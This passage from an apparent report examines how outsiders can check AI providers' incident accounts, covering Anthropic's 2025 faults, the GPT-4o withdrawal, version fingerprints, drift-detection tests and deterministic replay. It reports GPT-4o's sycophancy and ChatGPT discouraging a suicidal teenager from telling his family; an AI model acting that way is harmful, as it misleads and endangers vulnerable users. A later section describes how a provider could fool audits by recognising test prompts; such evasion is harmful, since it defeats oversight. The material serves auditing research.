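Both GPT-4o and Grok failed after someone deliberately changed the model or its instructions. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three infrastructure faults had made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September. It had not announced any new models that would explain the change.

- **Routing:** From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.
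- **Corrupted output:** A wrong setting on 25 August occasionally made very unlikely words probable. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.
- **Word selection:** Another change on the same day exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processors. It could make the system discard the most likely next word.

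Users had complained for weeks, but their complaints were inconsistent because each fault affected different models and servers at different times. Anthropic's tests did not clearly show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

An outside tester would have done little better at detecting the fault. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to reach it again, so one tester could have seen the fault repeatedly while another never saw it. Even if 0.8% of requests had gone to the wrong server at random, the probability that 100 test questions all reached the right one would have been 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%.

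The compiler fault also shows why a copy of the weights may not be enough for a replay. Its effects depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The weights themselves were sound, so an investigator who ran them on different processors would have received good answers and might have concluded that the users were mistaken.

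Anthropic published a similar report in April 2026 about Claude Code, its programming tool. In March, the company had lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning, then made a faulty change, meant to save time, that caused the tool to repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. In April, it added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the code the tool wrote worse. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. Unlike ChatGPT, Claude Code runs partly on the customer's own computer, as a program with numbered releases. A customer who had kept an older release could compare its settings and instructions with those of newer releases to check part of Anthropic's explanation independently.

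### Deaths and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, filed one of them in August. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

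Adam died two weeks before the update that made GPT-4o notorious for sycophancy. ChatGPT was probably running GG in his last days, unless OpenAI was testing another version on his account. OpenAI ended the sycophancy episode by restoring GG on 28 April, so the rollback may have brought back the version involved in his death. His conversations lasted for months and probably spanned several versions, and only OpenAI's records can match each message to the version that answered it.

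After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That does not establish how far they had degraded in Adam's case. To find out, an expert would have to repeatedly give the old version the whole conversation up to a certain message, then compare its answers with those it gave to the same message in a new conversation.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no request or court order to preserve a version of GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that nobody asked, since lawyers usually make such demands in private letters. A better-known order, issued by a federal judge in May 2025 in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, required OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September. Logs preserve what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't show what it would have written with a different prompt or stronger safeguards.

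OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It brought the model back for paying users within days because many of them missed it, then withdrew it again on 13 February 2026. Later that month it also retired the alias that gave developers access to the version used in ChatGPT. Developers could still use the dated snapshots from 2024 at the time, but these predated the spring 2025 versions.

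OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o probably deprived the plaintiffs of less evidence than it seems. The GPT-4o that customers could choose in early 2026 may not have been the version from March or April 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI had also begun sending some sensitive conversations to newer models, whichever model the user had selected, so an expert who chose GPT-4o that autumn and described a crisis might have received an answer from GPT-5. After the withdrawal, the plaintiffs could no longer roughly compare GPT-4o with newer models without OpenAI's permission. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists had made such a comparison in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

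Such a comparison may have legal value. The Raines sued in a California state court. California, like the federal courts, generally bars plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence. But its supreme court held in 1974, in Ault v. International Harvester, that the bar does not cover strict liability, under which a plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence. The Raines have pleaded both negligence and strict liability, so they may be able to use the safer behaviour of later models as evidence that GPT-4o was defectively designed.

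OpenAI can withdraw a model from customers without deleting it. By February 2026 the Raines' suit was six months old, so OpenAI already had a duty to keep relevant evidence. If it still has the versions from the spring of 2025, the plaintiffs can ask the court for access to them. Now that the public product has been retired, they have no other way to get access.

### Checking a candid report

| Case | Who held the failed version | What the company published | What outsiders could check |
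|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI | Training changes, missed tests, dates of the rollback | Screenshots, leaked prompts, the restored version |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI | Time of the prompt change, later prompts | Public replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | Timeline and the instructions it blamed | Public replies, and the effect of those instructions on a Grok model |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | xAI, and X for its own service | New limits on editing | Public requests and images, and whether the limits worked |
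| Claude, August–September 2025 | Anthropic | Causes, dates, shares of requests | Saved answers |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Anthropic, and customers for the program on their computers | Three changes with dates | Settings and instructions in older releases |
| GPT-4o death lawsuits | OpenAI, if it kept the versions | A general admission about long conversations | Transcripts, and whatever OpenAI discloses in court |

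The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second report to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison is fair as far as the report's level of detail. But while customers can see that a website works again after an outage, ChatGPT users in May 2025 could not easily tell whether its flattery had returned to an acceptable level or had only become less obvious.

Much of what these companies reported is credible. OpenAI admitted that it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed faults its customers noticed. A company gains little by inventing such mistakes. The companies also disclosed details that outsiders could not have discovered by questioning the models, such as the new reward signal and the 0.8% of misrouted requests.

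Hill and Valentino-DeVries partly check OpenAI's report, using accounts from its employees instead of its software. They confirm that the testers had concerns and that the company gave priority to its usage figures. But OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both statements can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Even so, OpenAI's version makes the launch decision look less informed than the employees' account does, just as its description of the restored model made the rollback look more complete.

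That correction took seven months and depended on employees willing to talk, some anonymously. In Benavides, the car's copy of the crash data proved Tesla's search wrong. No customer has a copy of GPT-4o, so if OpenAI searched its archive for the version from April 2025 and mistakenly reported that it was gone, the Raines would have little chance of proving otherwise.

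## Outside measurement of version labels and unannounced changes

Customers can't copy a hosted model, but while it is in service they can note its version name and save its answers. Outside researchers have tested both kinds of record and found that the version name is weak evidence of what was running. Saved answers can reveal that a model has changed if someone saved enough of them before the change.

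### What providers publish about versions

Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and of seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that serve models from several developers. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and safety evaluations, plus four more for the hosts. One person scored them all, using public documents and ordinary developer access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so a second rater might have decided some borderline cases differently.

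| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names that distinguish one release from another | 9 |
| Figures from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that its aliases currently point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot customers can call | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to check that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 |

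Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall award it the point for this with reservations. Anthropic states that it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so readers cannot tie every figure to the released model.

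GPT-5 is a more typical case. OpenAI published detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers call a snapshot named "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI's safety report does not link that name to the other two. After an incident, an investigator might find the exact snapshot name in a customer's log and still be unable to tell whether the pre-launch tests covered that snapshot.

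The zero in the last row means that customers have to trust the name the provider puts in each response. It does not mean that companies serve different models from the ones they test. Among the hosts, Replicate comes closest to offering a check. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, so a customer who noted the hash can query the same version later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

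Aliases are less informative than snapshots. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over 19 months the name covered ten documented releases. Someone who saved a harmful answer from "deepseek-chat" could still work out the probable release from the date, because DeepSeek publishes release notes. Chat app users have even less information. Seven of the nine companies offer both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

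The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not have. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. A customer's record of an incident therefore needs to include the names of both the host and the model.

### Referential stability

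Ristea and Mavroudis also express their idea of a stable model name in symbols. They write *i* for the name, *s* for a configuration and *r* for the process that leads from one to the other when somebody sends a request. The result can depend on circumstances *c*, such as the time or the user's region, so they write it as *r*(*i*; *c*). The name is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if there is a single configuration *s* such that

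*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

They call this property referential stability and write it as stable(*r*, *i*, *C*). As the notation shows, stability depends on the period and the conditions of use as well as the name. "GPT-4o" may have been stable over a single afternoon in April 2025, but not over the whole month. A dated snapshot could be stable within one country but not across two, if requests go through different safety filters in each.

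Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable when it leads to materially different configurations, a qualification that affects how to read their measurements.

#### OpenAI's backend fingerprint

One of OpenAI's programming interfaces returns a short code called the system fingerprint with each answer. The company says this code identifies the backend configuration that served the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account in batches of 100, with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed random seed, so that only the time varied.

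| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Kind of name | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | Snapshot | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | Snapshot | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | Snapshot | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | Alias | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | Snapshot | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | Alias | 223 |

They conclude that none of the six names, including the dated snapshots, is stable enough to serve as a reference. They are right that the fingerprint is a poor version label. Two responses drawn at random from the gpt-4.1 records have at most a 7.2% chance of sharing a fingerprint, and even for the steadiest snapshot the chance is at most 18.8%. An investigator who compares the fingerprint on the answer from an incident with the fingerprint on a new answer will usually find a difference, whether or not anything important has changed.

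Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes but did not compare the answers behind them, so they have not shown that the configurations were materially different or that the dated snapshots behaved differently from one request to the next. OpenAI has not published exactly what determines the code, which could change when a request goes to another group of servers or when engineers update supporting software.

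A few months earlier, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had looked for changes in behaviour by testing 189 endpoints every hour (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). An endpoint is one model as one company offers it through a programming interface. The group detected no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they followed from June to December 2025. They tracked those 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate across all providers, the endpoints would have changed about six times in that period.

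The tracking ended before the fingerprint study began, so this is not a direct refutation. The method also compares each day's answers with the previous day's, so it would not flag a constant mixture of slightly different servers. But if the codes varied as much in 2025 as in 2026, most of that variation probably had little effect on the answers.

The codes may be more useful for identifying a snapshot than for detecting a change. Two of the dated gpt-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, as one would expect if the alias pointed to that snapshot. A code saved with a harmful answer could therefore help reveal which snapshot produced it, if someone had collected codes for the dated snapshots at the time. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

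### Comparing old answers with new ones

Outsiders can also test behaviour directly by asking the same questions before and after a suspected change. The auditor has to find out whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain, because even an unchanged model does not reliably give identical answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to two open models on their own machines and through commercial services, with the randomness turned off, and the answers never matched exactly.

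A small invented example shows how a test can do this.

1. In March, an auditor asks a model ten times to name a fruit. She saves nine answers of "apple" and one of "pear".
2. In June, she asks ten more times and gets three apples and seven pears. The share of apples has fallen by 60 percentage points.
3. She mixes the 20 answers together and deals them at random into two groups of ten. If the model has not changed, the labels "March" and "June" carry no information, and a random deal is as likely as the real one to produce a large gap.
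4. She repeats the deal thousands of times. The two groups differ by 60 points or more in about 2% of the deals.
5. Before starting, she had decided to treat anything below 5% as a change, so she concludes that the model has changed.

Statisticians call this a permutation test. It is weak with so few answers. If one more of the June answers had been "apple", the figure in step 4 would have been 5.7% and the auditor would have reported no change, even if there had been one.

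The threshold also sets the rate of false alarms. At 5%, an unchanged model will trigger an alarm in up to one test in 20, which is tolerable for a single audit but not for continuous monitoring. An auditor who tests every hour runs 8,760 tests a year and could expect up to 438 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so nearly every alarm would be false. With a threshold of 0.1%, the auditor would get at most about nine false alarms a year, but would miss more of the small changes or need many more answers to find them.

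### Tests of commercial services

Most answers are longer than "apple", and a model may never write the same paragraph twice, so an auditor cannot simply count them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar the answers are. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same character or word fragment. They then calculate

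*D* = (average similarity between two old answers) + (average similarity between two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between an old answer and a new one).

If the model has not changed, old answers resemble new ones about as much as they resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. *D* increases as the two groups get further apart. Random deals like the auditor's then show how large *D* would be by chance alone.

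In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered several open models by quantising them or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, their test detected 77.4% of alterations in the median case, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints through which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those produced by Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

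The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, and that the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication. The more important limit is that the researchers had Meta's weights and could generate reference answers at any time. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for GPT-4o, so the reference for a closed model has to be the same service at an earlier date.

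Cai and colleagues examined how such audits fail. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of full-precision models from that of quantised ones, but the classifiers did no better than guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%. When they applied Gao and colleagues' test to smaller quantised models, it detected the difference less than 20% of the time. When they simulated a provider that sends 20% of requests to a quantised version, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an unchanged model. Such a test could easily have missed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, which affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour.

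#### Cheaper monitoring

One audit before an incident and one after it may be months apart, with several updates in between. Frequent tests can date a change more precisely, but they used to be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues report that one project, which put benchmark questions to five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues' own method needs only one token, a word or fragment of a word, from each answer. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send the prompt "x" repeatedly and record these values. They average each token's values separately for the old and new samples, calculate the mean absolute difference between the averages, and use a permutation test to judge whether chance could explain it.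 In the laboratory this was often enough to detect a single step of further training, because such a step usually shifts all the weights slightly. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only text. With randomness set to its minimum, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and either may appear. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. To find these "border inputs", the researchers try very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They then record 50 answers to each border input and later compare them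 with three new ones.

With only three new answers, a test with a single prompt would raise a false alarm 25% of the time, because if two tokens are exactly tied, the probability that all three answers begin with the same one is 2 × (½)³. The researchers therefore used five prompts. If the answers are independent, all five ties would seem broken by chance only about once in a thousand tests. In live monitoring, they also required a change to persist for at least four days.

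| Method | What the provider must return | Estimated cost of hourly tests for a year | Results on live endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | Text | $332 | Laboratory comparison only |
| Gao and colleagues' equality test | Text | $146 | 11 of 31 differed from Meta's weights |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 | 8 of 53 changed within 23 days |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |

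The cost estimates come from the two papers by Chauvin and colleagues and assume GPT-4.1 prices. The set-ups differ somewhat, and the researchers designed the two cheap methods as well as the laboratory benchmark that compared them with the others. Still, the cost differences are so large that a university or a consumer group could afford to monitor hundreds of endpoints with the cheap methods.

Few of the detected changes have a confirmed explanation. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes in mid-2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the eight changes found with border inputs matches a public notice. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" with a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Together AI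 had recorded the change in its change log, but a customer who had not read the log could have believed that the name, with its precise version number, still referred to the old model.

### From an alarm to a cause

All these tests compare answers, and many different causes can change a model's answers in similar ways. In December 2025 a monitor run by Leshin, Shah and colleagues raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026). Parasail explained that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change at another endpoint, where the probabilities had stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them were different. They suspect a superficial change in how the software converts between tokens and text. In each case the alarm established only that the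 output had changed, although neither case resembles Together AI's replacement of a whole model.

The size of a statistical difference does not reliably indicate its importance. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the statistical distance between two endpoints and the difference in their scores on a programming test. A new writing style may change every answer without harming anyone, while the loss of a single warning about drug interactions could be fatal and would probably not be detected with a general set of prompts.

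Short prompts also detect some kinds of change better than others. Chauvin and colleagues argue that most realistic changes to a model affect the first token of its output, which is plausible for changes to the weights. But a filter that acts only on questions about medicines would not affect the answer to "x", and a test of the provider's interface would not detect changes that a customer makes in its own product.

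In the invented pharmacy case, such a monitor would probably have detected the new model version on Tuesday. It could not have detected the pharmacy's patch to its instructions and documents on Thursday night, and it might have missed the provider's new filter. An investigator with only the monitor's record might conclude that the new model had stopped the wrong answers, although the patch had stopped them five days earlier. To detect the patch, someone would have had to question the pharmacy's own assistant regularly, preferably about medicines.

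Monitors can also get dates wrong. Leshin and colleagues send 800 short requests for each measurement and add up the evidence over successive measurements, which limits false alarms. When they changed a model's version, precision or serving software in the laboratory, their monitor detected the change at the next measurement. It took 18 hourly measurements to detect a small change to the randomness setting, from 0.7 to 0.6. Some services vary too much for an investigator to date an update this way. In November 2025, almost every measurement of the model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the developer's own endpoint triggered none.

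#### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The results of an early and widely cited study of changes in chatbots are easy to misread. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each model 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

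The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study confused behaviour with ability. A model may be able to solve a problem and still fail to do so when given a particular prompt. The study's figures largely support them. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to about four because the June version ignored the instruction to reason and just answered, almost always "not prime". When the researchers left the instruction out, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its lead over the June version had come from writing out its reasoning. The June version might have done much better with a prompt that made it do the same.

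The distinction matters for an investigation because the remedy for a lost ability might be to restore the old weights, while a new prompt might be enough to correct a change in behaviour. In either case, the fall in accuracy could do harm, because a program that relied on the old prompt would have started giving wrong answers in June.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different dates. Their results show that a newer version can behave very differently, but do not show whether a single dated snapshot changes over time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) repeats their finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, but wrongly adds that this happened "without any version change". OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 snapshots, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*,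 so outsiders can no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the comparison with better prompts.

### Answers saved before the incident

All of these tests require a sample of answers from the old version. An auditor can download an open model's weights and produce the sample later, but for a closed model, somebody must have asked it the questions and saved the answers while it was still in service.

The transcript of an incident is a sample of the system's earlier answers, but a very small one. Suppose an investigator puts the same question to the present system several hundred times and never gets the harmful answer. Either the system has changed or the answer was always rare, and one old answer is not enough to tell which. Ordinary customer logs have a similar weakness because they usually contain one answer to each of many questions, while the tests need many answers to the same few questions.

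Researchers have built suitable general-purpose archives. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. An archive like this can show whether the model changed between two dates, even if nobody suspected a change at the time. It is less likely to contain the specific question that later matters, such as one about ibuprofen and warfarin.

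An archive or monitor is perhaps most useful to an investigator when it shows no change. If frequent tests of the pharmacy's assistant had found the same behaviour from day 1 to day 45, the engineer would have had more reason to treat the system on day 45 as similar to the old one. Even a sensitive test that raised no alarms would not prove that the system was unchanged, because it may have missed a change that affected only certain questions or users.

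### Tests that the provider can recognise

Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that wants to hide a change to its system. Such a provider could search its logs for requests that look like tests, such as the prompt "x" sent every hour with a limit of one token. It could then save the old version's answers and return them whenever the same prompt arrived. It could also keep the old version running for those requests alone, or train the new version until it matched the old one on the test prompts. Ordinary customers would get the new behaviour, but the auditor would record no change.

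Cai and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model recognises questions from well-known benchmarks and sends them to the advertised model. The provider passes the audit and saves money on everything else. These papers treat evasion as a potential threat and do not report catching a provider doing it. Chauvin and colleagues point out that such cheating could leave inconsistencies elsewhere, and that its discovery would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

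Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for a provider to adapt to them. Ristea and Mavroudis propose that auditors publish some of their questions, so that others can repeat the test, and keep the rest private, replacing them from time to time. If the answers to the public questions stay the same while the answers to the private ones change, the provider has probably adapted to the public set.

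An auditor also needs old answers to the private questions, and can get them only by sending the questions to the provider. The questions are then in the provider's logs, and stay secret only while they look like ordinary traffic. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend spreading the requests over different accounts, locations and patterns of use. That makes monitoring slower and more expensive, and sending the same question ten or fifty times still looks suspicious.

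*DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer to each prompt from the service, which it compares with about 100 from a reference model on the auditor's own computer. This requires a copy of the model, which outsiders do not have for closed systems. A signed attestation from the provider's hardware would be harder to fool than any set of questions, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

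A provider can also obstruct tests without trying to deceive anyone. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. This blocked Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests on OpenRouter but not on OpenAI's own interface. Contract terms can also obstruct tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, expressly prohibits using its service for benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of its concerns. An outside group that wants to save a model's answers before an incident may therefore need permission from the company it intends to check.

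## Replay experiments on an unchanged version

A company may keep the version that failed and let investigators use it. If they repeat the question from the incident, they may get a harmless answer. An unchanged model can answer the same question in different ways, so this result neither rules out this version as the source of the failure nor shows that the company supplied the wrong one. What investigators can learn from a replay depends on why the answers vary and how many times they can run it.

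### Why an unchanged model varies

Much of the variation is deliberate. The software turns the model's scores for the possible tokens into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. The draws also depend on a starting number, the seed, so an investigator who has the seed can repeat them. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so in theory the choice involves no randomness.

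In practice, models' outputs still vary at temperature zero, as Cai and colleagues found. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A model's token scores come from very long sums, so adding in a different order shifts them slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one the model picks.

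The order of addition changes because servers process several customers' requests in a batch and divide up the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, and got different results for the same row. Repeating either calculation gives the same result every time. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the customer's transcript does not record.

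In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a server with standard settings on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Changing only the server's load changed its answers to 33 of them (2.5%).

Hardware and supporting software can also change a model's output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the factors that can alter the arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero while varying the batch size and the type and number of GPUs. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a competition mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 set-ups, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The test has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers can move the score that much. But reasoning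 models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. An investigator who runs archived weights on newer processors should expect different text even if nothing else has changed.

### A thousand identical prompts

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Nowrin's lecture slides about the lab's blog post, reports that the model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and that the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, according to the blog post *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

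Both are correct, so this difference was harmless. But if the eight answers had contained dangerous advice, an investigator who repeated the prompt 100 times would have had about a 45% chance of never seeing it, even with the temperature set to zero, assuming the runs were independent.

The lab then rewrote the three operations in which the model adds up long lists of numbers, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a commentary with the same title as the post, reports the slowdown. A test that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. After the lab improved one of the operations, it took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with standard software.

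### Deterministic servers

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open programs for running language models on servers, soon added deterministic modes based on this approach. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that the cost can fall on everyone using the server. With 11 ordinary requests at once, their server produced 931 tokens per second. When just one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415.

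Their alternative generates answers in the usual fast way, then recalculates recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token does not match, the server discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last match. The check adds work only for requests that need reproducible answers. A provider could check only medical questions, for example, but it would have to choose which requests to check before knowing which would cause harm.

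Xin and colleagues reduced the slowdown for all requests. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard settings, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They tested only two open models on four GPUs, so the figures may not carry over to a large commercial service. Still, the results weaken the argument that reproducible answers are too expensive to offer. *BlockLock* (2026) describes another approach that keeps the standard operations but fixes the size and shape of the batch. This approach wastes computing power on empty slots when the server has few users, and it does not guarantee the same answer at a different batch size.

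A mode that its developers call deterministic may not be deterministic for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define a system as deterministic if it always produces exactly the same scores at each position when the model, configuration, prompt and starting state for the random draws are the same. They tested two configurations of each program's deterministic mode. Three of the four configurations passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B all four failed some comparisons in every category.

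A model writes an answer one token at a time, but an investigator replaying it may feed in the finished transcript all at once, which groups the sums differently and can change the scores. On Gemma, vLLM's deterministic mode gave identical scores in only 5 of 384 such comparisons with one configuration and 192 with the other. Many of these differences would be too small to change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues also built their own server, which was slower than the standard modes but gave matching scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

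All these systems generate text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that using the same seed does not guarantee the same picture from a text-to-image model, and identified no equivalent fix that had been evaluated. The European Commission might therefore be unable to recreate a particular image even with the old version of Grok.

#### What the archive has to contain

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

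*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*).

*x* is the prompt, *s* is the seed, *M* is the model's code and weights, and *D* is the deployment, including the server program and GPUs. *T* is a set of values that the system tunes for the expected traffic, and *B* is everything about the batch, such as the other requests in it. A server is batch-invariant if changing *B* never changes the output *y*. Investigators then don't need to know who else was using the service, but they still need all the other terms, and a company that has archived only the weights is missing the code in *M*.

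*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproduction a tractable engineering problem, and the 2026 results support this for the model itself. But the provider must turn on deterministic mode before the incident. If the harmful answer came from an ordinary server, a deterministic one may never reproduce it. In the Feynman example, the deterministic server might answer "Queens" every time. A thousand such runs with the same seed would amount to one observation, so an investigator who counted them as a thousand clean tests would badly overestimate the version's safety.

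### Checking an answer without regenerating it

Investigators can test whether they have the right version without waiting for it to repeat the harmful answer. *DiFR* presents a method that feeds the saved prompt and answer to a trusted copy of the model. At each position, it compares the saved token with the one the copy would have chosen after the same preceding text. It measures the gap between them as

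*δ* = [*ℓ*(*t̂*) + *T* · *g*(*t̂*)] − [*ℓ*(*t\**) + *T* · *g*(*t\**)],

where *ℓ* is a token's score, *g* a random number determined by the seed, and *T* the temperature. The saved token is *t\** and the copy's choice is *t̂*. If they are the same, *δ* is zero. If rounding has tipped a near-tie, *δ* is small, and if the saved answer came from a different model, large gaps should keep appearing.

This method generates each token from the saved text before it, so one mismatch does not change every later token, as it can in an ordinary replay. When the provider had followed the stated configuration, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model quantised to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It was less sensitive when the original run and the replay used different GPUs. With one model, this made it hard to detect a rise in temperature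 from 1.0 to 1.1.

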